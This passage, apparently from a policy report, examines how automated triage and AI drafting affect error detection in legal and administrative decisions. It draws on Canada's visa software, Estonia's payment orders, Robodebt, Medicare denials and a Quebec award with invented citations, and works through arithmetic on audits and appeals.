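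A judge can also decide case by case what counts as clear-cut. In 2026, Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, passed a law that allows administrative courts to decide "clear-cut cases" without a hearing. This approach is probably safer than any of the six tests because a judge still deals with the case, but it saves only the hearing.

### Canada's rules for visitor visas

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), has used machine learning to sort visitor visa applications since 2018. Its method relies on both the routine nature of the applications and a form of machine confidence. In *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, Nalbandian (2021) considers it a safeguard that the department began with decisions officers make often and in much the same way.

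The software uses two sets of rules, according to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on government files released under the Access to Information Act. For applications from China, IRCC's Beijing office wrote "officer rules" using statistics, industry trends and historical data. The software applies these first, then "model rules", which a commercial statistics program derived from earlier applications and officers' decisions on them.

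The program built a decision tree, which sorts applications into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree might separate people who have held a Canadian visa from those who have not, then divide each group by another fact in the application. Each application ends up in exactly one group. The program tried millions of combinations of facts to find groups whose members had consistently received the same decision. If officers had approved 990 of the 1,000 past applicants in a group, for example, the program could predict approval for the next member with 99% confidence.

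That figure measures agreement with officers, who can be wrong. If 30 of those 990 approvals were mistakes, the program would learn them too. If officers had wrongly refused many students from one region, future students from there would be less likely to reach the fast group, even though nobody had written a rule against them. IRCC has experts check the rules against the law and reviews them for discriminatory effects. These checks should catch obvious problems, but an unfair pattern that arises from several innocent-looking facts is harder to spot.

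Past decisions are also a weak guide when an applicant's life has changed. IRCC cites some people approved in the previous ten years as an example of routine applicants. A man who visited Toronto twice and left on time may since have lost his business and his reasons to return home. Unless the rules also cover such changes, he will look like an easy case.

### What the software approves

An officer deciding on a visitor visa must consider eligibility (whether the applicant meets the programme's requirements) and admissibility, which includes security and criminal checks. For routine applications, the software approves eligibility by itself. An officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision, and can overturn the software's eligibility finding.

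IRCC (2022) reported that the system let it assess routine files 87% faster. If that means 87% less time, a 30-minute assessment would take about four minutes. The system also sorts the remaining applications by complexity and distributes them to officers.

The department sends a percentage of the files that the software would approve to officers for full review, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). This is close to a random audit if the department picks the files at random and the officers do not know what the software found. It is one of the best features of the Canadian system because it can expose wrong approvals that no applicant would report. But the briefing gives neither the percentage nor the results, so outsiders cannot use it to estimate an error rate.

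In two other programmes listed in IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, software goes further and gives some applicants final approval. One is the electronic travel authorisation, which many visa-exempt travellers need before flying to Canada, and the other is a temporary programme for Ukrainians. Officers wrote all the rules for both, so neither relies on patterns that software found in past decisions.

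### Why officers keep the refusals

The software never refuses an application or recommends a refusal. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026) says that trained officers make all refusals and remain accountable for them. Leaving refusals to officers seems to be largely a policy choice. Canadian immigration law allows automated systems to make decisions, and the department rated the visa system's impact as moderate, a level at which the federal directive doesn't require a human to decide.

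Keeping officers involved also matters in practice because a refused applicant can ask the Federal Court to review the decision, and the court expects reasons that respond to the evidence. Refusing an applicant because officers had usually refused similar people would not address her explanation of why her situation was different.

Automating only approvals changes who suffers from the machine's mistakes. If the software could also refuse people, and it wrongly rejected a qualified woman, she would miss her sister's wedding. Software that can only approve sends her file to an officer instead, so the same mistake may only make her wait longer. When the software wrongly approves someone, the applicant benefits and the public is harmed, for example if he works illegally. Later applicants may also suffer if the department responds by tightening its rules.

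This protection depends on officers judging the remaining files afresh. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 800 qualify, and the software correctly approves 600. Officers receive the other 400 files, of which 200 deserve refusal. That is half of the files they see, compared with one in five of all applications.

An officer would be right to expect more refusals among applications that were not automatically approved. But if she holds both the lack of automatic approval and the thin travel history that caused it against an applicant, she counts the same fact twice. Meurrens Law raises a similar concern that officers who know an application's tier may be swayed by it. IRCC trains officers not to refuse an application just because it was not automatically approved. The training addresses the right problem, though comparing officers' decisions with and without knowledge of the tier would show whether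 it works.

A court cannot copy this arrangement for disputes between two parties, because automatically approving a buyer's claim also means ruling against the seller. If the approval is wrong, the seller bears the loss unless someone else covers it, as eBay sometimes does.

### From two countries to most of the department

The first pilot, on applications from China, was in 2017, according to Meurrens Law. IRCC put the system into use for China and India in 2018. By January 2022, IRCC had used it to process more than a million applications, and that month it extended the system to visitor visa applications from every other country.

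By then the department had already started on more consequential cases. From April to October 2021, it tried a model with seven rules that sorted applications from spouses and partners already in Canada into a "Green Bin" for simple cases and a "Standard Bin". In October 2022 it added applications from visitors asking to extend their stay, followed by work permits for young people in late 2023 and applications from spouses and partners overseas in May 2024. Immigration News Canada reported a further model for study permit extensions in November 2025. The outlet puts the total at more than seven million applications since 2017.

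The stakes were much higher in the later programmes than in the first. A wrongful delay may make a tourist miss a holiday, but it may keep a wife apart from her husband for months. The decisions may also have been harder, since judging whether a marriage is genuine differs from judging whether a tourist will go home. IRCC assessed the new models separately rather than simply applying its visa rules to these families. It also continued to leave refusals to officers as it expanded, which is a better safeguard than a good record on tourist visas would have been.

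### Reviews and court rulings

The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the visa system in 2018. According to the record for IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), this review does not cover everything in the federal directive on automated decisions, which took effect in 2019. IRCC published the review with its own assessment in 2022, shortly before announcing the worldwide extension.

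Courts have so far accepted the use of such tools. According to Meurrens Law, the Federal Court held in *Luk v. Canada* (2024) that using algorithms or AI to process applications is not in itself unfair. Most of the other well-known rulings concern Chinook, a separate spreadsheet tool that displays applicants' information and helps officers write reasons. IRCC says Chinook does not use AI or recommend decisions.

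In *Haghshenas* (2023), the court held that a decision must be judged on whether it is reasonable, whether or not AI played a part. To rule otherwise would "elevate process over substance", in words quoted in *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence*, a commentary from the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association. Applicants have had more success challenging the officer's reasons. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes how the court set aside a refusal in *Mehrara* (2024) because the officer had not properly answered detailed evidence about the applicant's study plans. The court did not find that Chinook had caused the error.

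Applicants may struggle to show that a tool caused an error. Karas (2026) points out in *AI and accountability* that they have to connect the technology to a flaw in their own case but often cannot get the information to do so. In *Mehrara*, the judge cautioned that routinely deleting material generated by processing tools may not be good practice. According to Meurrens Law, IRCC also purged the reports that its 2021 spousal model produced for officers.

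These rulings establish that IRCC may use software to help process applications. They contain almost no evidence about whether the software sorts applications correctly, because people sue after a refusal, and someone the software wrongly approved has no reason to.

### Estonia's robot judge

In March 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge" for small claims. Others repeated the story, including Vasdani's *Estonia set to introduce 'AI judge' in small claims court* (2019), which gave the limit as €7,000. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the *Wired* article misleading and said there had never been such a project, or even an ambition to have one.

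The same statement described a plan to automate Estonia's order for payment, a debt-collection procedure that accounted for about half of all civil cases. The ministry considered it suitable because it had only a few well-defined steps. Computers already produced the documents and monitored the deadlines. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) describes the procedure as semi-automated. Software generates orders for claims of up to €8,000 from information the parties supply, while people check matters such as jurisdiction and whether the debtor received the papers. A creditor can enforce the resulting order like a judgment.

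The denial was therefore accurate about AI, but it could give the wrong impression of how much automation Estonian courts used. The payment procedure didn't need an AI judge because it mostly required no judgment. If the debtor did not respond, the creditor got the order. Tarvis (2025), in *Consumer Creditworthiness Assessment*, puts the number of applications at about 40,000 a year.

### When silence hides a legal defence

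Many of these claims came from companies that lend to consumers. Before making such a loan, an Estonian lender must find out the borrower's income, debts and regular expenses and satisfy itself that she can repay. If it doesn't, the law reduces the interest to a low statutory rate and cancels the lender's other charges.

Suppose a woman borrows €1,000 for a year at 45% interest, just under the legal maximum that Tarvis gives for the yearly cost of a loan. She would owe €1,450 at the end, but only €1,040 if the lender had never asked about her income and the statutory rate were 4%. The contract and the unpaid balance would look the same either way, so software that checked only those would miss the €410 difference.

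She has 15 days to object and does not have to give reasons, but the papers she receives do not tell her whether or how the lender checked her finances. Even if she knows the law, she may have reason not to object. According to a debt collector quoted in ERR News' *Suspension of payment order processing challenges quick loan business model*, objecting moves the case to an ordinary court, where the debtor's fees are around 20 times higher. If winning would save her €410 and losing would cost her an extra €950, objecting would make financial sense only if her chance of winning were above about 70%.

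Estonia tried to screen out unlawful loans. Since 2018, its payment procedure has excluded claims based on excessive late-payment interest or on credit that costs more than the law allows, according to the Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs (2026). Software can check a rate against a legal maximum, but the rate doesn't show whether the lender asked about the borrower's rent.

In November 2023 Estonia's Supreme Court ruled that courts must examine possible breaches of the lending rules even if the borrower raises no defence, in payment orders as well as ordinary cases. Judges concluded that the fast procedure gave them no way to examine this, and in 2025 the courts stopped processing such claims for the time being. Kai Härmand, head of the civil division of the Harju District Court, told ERR News that "we're just creating more debtors" (*Estonian courts stop processing expedited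 payment orders in payday loan cases*). Tarvis describes limits from May 2025 that let creditors claim no more than the statutory rate of interest.

The Supreme Court has since asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the right to object is enough to protect borrowers. The case is pending, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-572/26, Kangi*. The EU court has already ruled that national courts must check on their own initiative whether a lender assessed the borrower's ability to repay. If it applies the same principle here, Estonia may have to keep consumer loans out of the fast procedure.

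Moving these cases to judges has drawbacks as well. In *Selgitustaotlus* (2026), a letter to the justice minister, the lender TF Bank complains that county courts have assigned consumer credit cases to judges only in very limited numbers since January 2026. TF Bank has an obvious interest in collecting faster, but its complaint shows the difficulty of reclassifying a large group of cases as hard, since somebody then has to hear them.

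When people offered no defence, Estonia and Michigan both treated that as evidence that they had none, a mistake that better software would not have fixed.

### Coverage, selective risk and a contaminated pile

Computer scientists study a version of the sorting problem called selective prediction. A system decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases.

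Suppose a system would get 60 of 1,000 cases wrong if it decided them all. Its coverage would be 100% and its selective risk 6%. If it keeps the 600 cases in which it is most confident, passes the rest to people, and makes six mistakes, coverage falls to 60% and selective risk to 1%. The risk falls only if the system tends to be less confident in the cases it would get wrong. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the 600 cases will contain about 36 mistakes, and the risk will still be about 6%.

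Outsiders need both selective risk and coverage to judge a system, because an institution can make selective risk look good by giving the system very little to do, and coverage alone doesn't show how many of the system's decisions are wrong. Canada's figures for speed and volume give some idea of how much work the software handles, but an outsider would need the results of the human reviews to estimate the risk.

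Even a small number of misrouted cases can account for most of the errors. Take a pile of 10,000 cases that an institution has classed as easy, of which 3% are in fact hard. The machine gets 0.5% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones wrong:

- 9,700 easy cases × 0.5% = about 49 errors
- 300 hard cases × 30% = 90 errors

The total is about 139 errors, or 1.4% of the pile, nearly three times the rate on easy cases alone. About two thirds of the errors come from the 3% of cases that should not have been there. The result depends heavily on how many hard cases get in:

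| Hard cases in the "easy" pile | Error rate for the whole pile | Share of errors from hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 38% |
| 3% | 1.4% | 65% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 87% |

At 3%, halving the machine's error rate on easy cases would prevent about 24 mistakes, while halving the number of misrouted cases would prevent about 44. An institution in this position should therefore put more effort into sorting cases than into improving the machine on cases it already decides well.

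It also needs to test the machine on the right cases. If the developers measure accuracy on examples that experts have confirmed are easy, they will find an error rate of 0.5% and miss the hard cases misrouted into the easy pile. A random audit of the pile would include those cases, but reviewers would expect to find only about four errors in a sample of 300. They would need a much larger sample to learn which kinds of hard case were getting through.

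### Can language models tell what is hard for them?

A language model could in principle sort the cases by reading each file and referring the difficult ones to a person. It could take into account the message about the buyer's move, which sorting by a money limit leaves out. This works only if the model can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong.

According to a literature review in the report of a 2026 experiment, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that language models are often overconfident about material they answer incorrectly, and Griot and colleagues (2025) found that the models lack the self-monitoring needed for reliable reasoning. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 language models 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with one correct answer. The models answered every problem with and without an added passage that looked relevant but had no bearing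 on the answer. In a separate request, they rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 and were told not to solve it.

The misleading passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average. It did the most damage on problems that the models had rated as easy in their original form:

| Model's own rating | Correct without the passage | Correct with the passage | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
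| Easiest quarter | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 |
| Second quarter | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 |
| Third quarter | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 |
| Hardest quarter | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 |

Part of this pattern arises because a model cannot lose accuracy on a problem it never solves. Even without the misleading passage, models failed every attempt at 42% of the problems they rated hardest, compared with 14% of those they rated easiest. When Akimitsu left out problems that a model solved less than a fifth of the time, the pattern ran in the same direction but was no longer statistically clear. The evidence that easy-rated problems are especially fragile is therefore only suggestive, though there is much stronger evidence that they are not safe.

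The ratings would have made a poor sorting test even without the misleading passages. Suppose the models had kept the problems in the two easiest quarters, about 55% of the total, and passed the rest on. Their error rate would have fallen only from 40% to 33%. With a misleading passage in every problem, the error rate on the ones they kept would have been 49%. The models recognised many of the hardest problems, so their ratings could help remove the worst cases, but they could not establish that the remaining ones were easy.

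Two other checks would also have missed many of the errors. An institution might ask a model the same question several times and refer the case to a person if the answers differ. But the misleading passage barely changed how often the models repeated their answers. Models without a separate reasoning mode became slightly more consistent, and those that reasoned by default became slightly less so. An official might instead check whether the answer follows from the model's stated reasoning, but it did so about as often with the passage (85%) as without it (86%).

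The experiment has limits as evidence about disputes. Economics problems differ from legal ones, and Akimitsu notes that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large in law. The 38 models included older ones, and the most accurate did considerably better than the average. Rating a problem before solving it is a crude measure of confidence, and a system trained to refer uncertain cases might do better.

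But disputes give people a reason to add misleading details. Akimitsu's passages had a median length of 37 words, and a seller who wants to keep a buyer's money can write far more than that about an unrelated delivery. If the model still rates the case as easy, an official is unlikely to look at it.

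## Which errors come to light in small and large cases

When no official reviews a machine's decision, a mistake usually comes to light only if the losing party complains. Few people complain about small losses, so a system that draws hardly any complaints may be accurate, or its mistakes may each be too small for people to bother reporting.

### When an appeal is worth the trouble

Appealing a decision, like bringing a small claim, is worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. Suppose a marketplace wrongly refuses a buyer a 40-dollar refund. If she has a 60% chance of winning an appeal, her expected gain is 24 dollars, which is less than the cost of two hours of her time at 15 dollars an hour. If the refund were 4,000 dollars, her expected gain would be 2,400 dollars, and she would appeal even if it took her two full working weeks.

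The software could make the same mistake for the same reason in both cases, but the institution would probably hear about only the larger one. Even if the buyer would think an appeal worthwhile, she has to realise that the decision is wrong, know that she can challenge it and act before the deadline. People who gain from a mistake have no reason to report it.

### What 1,200 reversals can hide

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions. People appeal 2% of them, and reviewers reverse 60% of those. That makes 2,000 appeals and 1,200 known errors, or 1.2% of all decisions. The true number depends on how many of the people who suffered a wrong decision appealed:

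| Share of wronged people who appeal | Actual errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,200 | 1.2% |
| Half | 2,400 | 2.4% |
| One in four | 4,800 | 4.8% |
| One in ten | 12,000 | 12% |
| One in fifty | 60,000 | 60% |

The institution would have the same appeal rate and the same reversal rate in every row. If the reviewers are right, it can be sure of at least 1,200 errors, but it cannot learn from appeals alone how many more there are.

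The figures can also improve while the decisions stay the same. If a longer appeal form cuts the share of wronged people who appeal from one in ten to one in twenty, the 12,000 errors lead to 600 reversals instead of 1,200, and the system appears to make half as many errors.

Critics of automation can make the opposite mistake by applying the reversal rate to every decision. Suppose 12,000 of the 100,000 decisions are wrong, and 10% of the people who received them appeal, along with 800 (0.9%) of the other 88,000. Then 60% of the appeals involve a wrong decision, compared with 12% of all decisions.

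A random audit avoids both problems because the reviewers choose the cases. If the true error rate is 12%, reviewers who audit 400 cases should find about 48 errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 15%. If the true rate is 1.2%, they should find about five. At an hour per case, one person could do the work in ten weeks.

But auditors who read only the file the machine read will miss any error caused by information missing from it. If a buyer never uploaded her photograph of a broken vase, a careful reviewer may reject her claim too. To catch such mistakes, auditors have to contact the people involved, which takes longer than an hour and works only if they reply.

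### Four million denials by American health insurers

Real appeal figures can be consistent with a very wide range of error rates. Many members of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, belong to private plans known as Medicare Advantage. These plans often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must agree to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. KFF, an American health policy organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* that insurers denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of those denials, but 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

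That works out at about 470,000 appeals, of which 380,000 changed the result. Insurers got about 9% of their denials wrong if every unappealed denial was correct, and 81%, or 3.3 million, if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones. The true share is probably somewhere between, since a doctor is more likely to appeal when she has good evidence and the treatment matters, but some patients with a strong case will have been too ill to pursue it or will have settled for a cheaper treatment.

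A successful appeal does not always mean that the insurer made a mistake. A doctor may win by sending a scan she left out of the original request. The insurer's first decision might then have been reasonable given the file it had, even though the patient needed the treatment.

The data also leave out some requests that people gave up on. According to Becker's *53 million Medicare Advantage prior authorization requests in 2024*, KFF used figures insurers reported to the government, excluding withdrawn or dismissed requests. If a doctor withdraws a request because she expects a refusal, it never becomes a denial that anyone could appeal.

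A change in the appeal rate is also hard to interpret. KFF found that the rate had risen from 7.5% in 2019. This could mean that denials had got worse, or that more doctors had learned how often appeals succeed. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, people appealed 6.4% of denials in 2022. That programme requires authorisation for far fewer services, so its lower appeal rate is not good evidence that its denials are fairer.

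These totals include denials by people as well as by software, so they are evidence about appeals in general rather than about software in particular. Wrongly refusing medical care can do great harm, yet nearly nine in ten denials went unchallenged, so high stakes alone do not ensure that errors come to light.

### How Robodebt made debts out of averages

In Australia, people appealed against an automated system and often won, but the government kept using it. The scheme, known as Robodebt, claimed back welfare payments from people whose tax records did not match the income they had reported. It began as a pilot in 2015 and went online in September 2016.

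Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures came from employers and could cover a much longer period. The scheme therefore used income averaging, which spread the total evenly over the period, as Michigan's software did. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 from July to December, then stopped work and claimed benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no earnings. Averaged over the 26 fortnights of the tax year, her pay comes to A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$6,500 while on benefits. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar she earned, the scheme would calculate a debt of A$3,250.

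The government had compared tax and welfare records before Robodebt. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) explains that officers used to pick out the largest and most suspicious discrepancies and review each file, often asking the employer for more information. Robodebt largely removed the officers. It gave people an income figure and left them to disprove it, which reversed the burden of proof. The scheme covered payments as far back as 2010–11, so someone might need payslips from a café that had closed years earlier.

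If the student's explanation did not satisfy the department, it treated the discrepancy as a debt. It did the same if she did not reply, because Australia, like Michigan, treated silence as an admission. The department could also add a 10% "recovery fee" on the assumption that she was at fault, which would bring her total to A$3,575. To collect debts, it deducted money from people's benefits, took their tax refunds or sent debt collectors.

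In-house government lawyers identified the problem in late 2014, before the scheme began. They advised that the law required the department to use what a person had actually earned in each fortnight. The proposal that went to the Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The government expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this one.

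The Commonwealth unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). That is an average claim of about A$4,100 and an average recovery of just under A$2,000. Although the claims were unlawful, some of these people did owe something when officials recalculated their debts from real payslips.

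These sums were small for a court, but many of the people who had to pay them had very little. The larger recoveries could be devastating. In *'Grossly disappointing'*, Wilson and Brown describe how the welfare agency took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She had just finished maternity leave and could not afford medical care for her sick daughter.

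### Rulings that nobody published

People who received a demand could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. The judge who approved the first settlement in 2021 noted that many of these people were marginalised or vulnerable and poorly equipped to understand or contest the debts. They also had far fewer resources and much less information than the government.

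Those who did appeal had a good chance of success. According to Kyrou, the tribunal's first tier questioned the legal basis of income averaging in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted averaging in about 114, so about 79% of these decisions went against the method. The fault affected everyone whose debt rested on averaging, but the 431 decisions amount to only one for every 1,000 people with an unlawful debt. They are not a full count of successful challenges, because other people may have won their appeals on different grounds.

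The first tier heard cases in private, usually with only the claimant present, and did not publish its decisions. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He had asked the department to address specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions left two of the questions unanswered.

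The department's lawyers concluded that it had no grounds to challenge Carney's ruling. The department accepted the result for that claimant but did not tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases, although its duties in litigation required it to. It kept using averaging for everyone else, on the basis that some tribunal members still accepted the method.

Claimants who won had no reason to appeal, and the department never took those rulings to the second tier, which usually published its decisions. In May 2018 the internal advice was not to appeal one case because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. Losing a single case cost the department a few thousand dollars, while a public defeat would have threatened A$1.76 billion in debts.

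Senior officials could also be unaware of the tribunal's decisions. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the official inquiry that she had not read the key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per person, though most of the staff presumably had other work. Someone could at least have counted how often the tribunal rejected the same method.

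An appeal system can therefore fail because most people who receive a wrong decision never appeal, or because the institution settles each successful appeal without checking whether the same fault affects others. Better software could have avoided Robodebt's crude averaging, but the way the department handled the appeals it lost would have hidden other faults too.

### The Royal Commission and compensation

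Public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averages until November 2019, the month six people began a class action. It set up a Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, in August 2022. The commission's July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

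The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of legal basis. She was equally dismayed that four official checks had done nothing to hinder the scheme, according to the preface reproduced in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the country's financial regulator. The checks were the Ombudsman, the information commissioner, the office that oversees government legal work, and the tribunal itself. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the report's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in Carney's rulings and others like them. By not appealing, the department also avoided the bad publicity.

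One of those checks had received misleading information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) began investigating in April 2025 and found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in corrupt conduct. According to Wilson and Brown, one was a deputy secretary who misled the Ombudsman during an investigation in 2017. The other had misled a department over the Cabinet submission in 2015. The commission did not refer either person for prosecution, because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

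The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including publishing first-tier rulings that reach significant conclusions of law, letting independent experts examine the rules behind automated decisions, and considering a body with the power to audit those decisions. In 2024 Kyrou, a judge, was confident that a bill to replace the tribunal would prevent a repeat. The bill would require the new tribunal to publish important rulings and report systemic problems to ministers, and would allow it to make a department attend hearings. He acknowledged that a department could still avoid an authoritative ruling by offering to settle. These are good reforms, but they can only expose mistakes that somebody has appealed.

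The first settlement, in 2021, gave claimants about A$112 million on top of refunds and cancelled debts. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants had not seen, including evidence of what officials knew. This led to a second settlement, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, of which A$475 million is for compensation.

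Most people who repaid an unlawful debt can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving any loss. Some others can receive A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. People with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers some people who became ill after a death that a demand had contributed to. Services Australia expects fixed payments to continue until March 2027 and individual payments to start in mid-2028, about 13 years after the pilot (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

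SBS reports that about 125,000 people registered. That is at most 29% of the 433,000 who faced unlawful claims. Some of those who didn't register may have been satisfied with a refund, and others may never have seen the notice. Compensation went only to people who came forward, even after a public inquiry and an apology from the prime minister.

### When the losing side has lawyers

More errors come to light in large cases because the losing party has more to gain and can usually afford to hire someone to look for them. A 20% chance of winning a $400,000 claim is worth $80,000, which is enough to pay a lawyer to read every line of the decision.

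In Canada, this kind of scrutiny led a court to set aside an arbitration award in April 2026. A Montreal adult care company said that a public health authority owed it about C$1.2 million for 2019 to 2022. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the company had missed a 90-day deadline for giving notice of the dispute. The company and its trade association then checked the sources he had cited.

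In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court found that the only authorities supporting an arbitrator's own reasoning did not exist: an article by a legal scholar, three court judgments and an earlier arbitration award. Nobody could find the article, and the reference numbers for the judgments led to unrelated cases. Justice Martin Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the result.

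The arbitrator gave a trade publication a different account, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). He said he wrote the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he did not check. If so, the tool supplied false support for a decision he had already made. The judge had no record of how the award was written and inferred what had happened from the invented sources.

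The ruling leaves open whether the award reached the right result. Quebec courts may not review the merits of an arbitration, and even an error of law is not enough to set an award aside. The judge rejected the argument that the deadline was contrary to public policy, because a higher court had already upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction case. He ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator, who could dismiss the claim again. If the first arbitrator had cited real cases but misread them, his award would probably have stood.

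Sheehan did not ban AI. He compared it to research assistants and clerks, who may help as long as the decision-maker remains responsible for the reasoning. He also said that an award might stand if its author had used AI very little or on a less important issue. The health authority had relied on rulings about Chinook, the spreadsheet tool used by Canadian immigration officers, but he found those cases different because the evidence in them showed that an officer had made the decision.

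Invented citations are unusually easy to prove because a lawyer can look up a case in minutes. Mayer Brown counts about 50 English court cases that have dealt with AI hallucinations. It is much harder to show that a draft gave too little weight to an invoice or misunderstood why a witness changed his account. Law360 asks how anybody could detect overreliance on AI without a glaring fault such as an invented citation. Better software will probably invent fewer sources, but subtler mistakes might remain, and readers would lose the easiest clue that nobody had checked the draft.

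In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, by contrast, the federal court never examined the accusation that an arbitrator had used ChatGPT, partly because the sum in dispute was below the court's minimum. The accusation may have been wrong, but such minimums leave some small disputes unexamined even when the loser is willing to challenge the decision.

Confidentiality can also hide errors in large arbitrations. A lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government said it was unclear how widely arbitrators use AI because the process is confidential. If the parties to a C$10 million dispute settle after one of them finds a mistake in the award, outsiders may never hear of the mistake.

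### Too few large cases to measure

Even when lawyers examine every decision, a small number of cases gives an unreliable error rate. Suppose a system drafts 40 large awards a year and gets 5% of them wrong. It will average two errors a year, but about one year in eight will have none. An institution might therefore widen the system's authority because of one lucky year.

Lawyers will also miss some errors. If they expose half, the system will average one known error a year, and more than a third of all years will have none. A small claims system with 100,000 decisions produces plenty of cases but exposes a much smaller share of its errors. An institution therefore cannot compare the two systems by complaints per thousand cases, because fewer complaints about small cases may only mean that less money was at stake.

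### A thousand drafts for one judge

In large cases, supporters of AI usually expect a person to check the machine's work before anyone has to appeal. This check helps only if the reviewer is willing and able to disagree with the draft. If 8% of drafts are wrong, a judge who catches three quarters of the errors leaves 2% of decisions wrong, while a judge who catches a quarter leaves 6%. The parties could not tell from the judge's signature how well the draft had been checked.

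Vos warned that, under economic and time pressure, a judge would end up approving 1,000 machine recommendations. According to Legal Futures, he said that AI can advise a judge in much less time than the judge needs to check the advice, and wondered how carefully judges would check it as they grew more confident in the software.

The arithmetic supports Vos's prediction. At 30 minutes each, 1,000 drafts would take 500 hours, more than 12 working weeks. But it is still a prediction, and judges with fewer files might check them well. Researchers could test this by giving the same files to two groups of judges, one with drafts that contain planted errors and one with no drafts, and comparing their decisions.

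A finished draft also removes a check that judges perform on themselves. The Quebec ruling quotes an earlier judgment, which observed that judges often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to write reasons for it. A judge who starts with a well-written draft can approve its conclusion without building the argument for it. Akimitsu's experiment with misleading passages suggests that reading the draft for consistency may not help much.

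Institutions can mistake a lack of corrections for accuracy. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 decisions for a judge and 50 are wrong. The judge picks 80 at random, spends half an hour on each, and signs the other 920 unread. She should find about four wrong drafts. If the court divides those four corrections by all 1,000 decisions, it will report an error rate of 0.4%, when the true rate is 5%. If it records which 80 drafts she read, it can divide by 80 instead and get the correct rate.

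## Whether reliability on easy cases predicts reliability on hard ones

If nearly all the cases a system has handled so far were easy, its total number of errors mostly reflects its performance on easy cases. Even an institution that found every error could not tell from that total how well the system handles hard cases.

### One record, three systems

A system's overall error rate is an average over the types of case it has decided, with each type counted according to its share of the caseload:

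overall error rate = (share of type 1 × error rate on type 1) + (share of type 2 × error rate on type 2) + …

Suppose a system has decided 10,000 cases, 100 of them hard, and a full review finds 100 errors. The overall error rate is 1%, but three very different systems could have produced it:

| Errors in 100 hard cases | Errors in 9,900 easy cases | Error rate on hard cases | Error rate on easy cases | Overall rate if half the next tier is hard |
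|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.5% | 25% |
| 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

An institution that knows only the total cannot tell which of these systems it has. It could safely promote the first, but the second would get a quarter of the cases in the next tier wrong. Sorting the 100 errors by type would show which system it has, if someone has read the cases closely enough to know which were hard.

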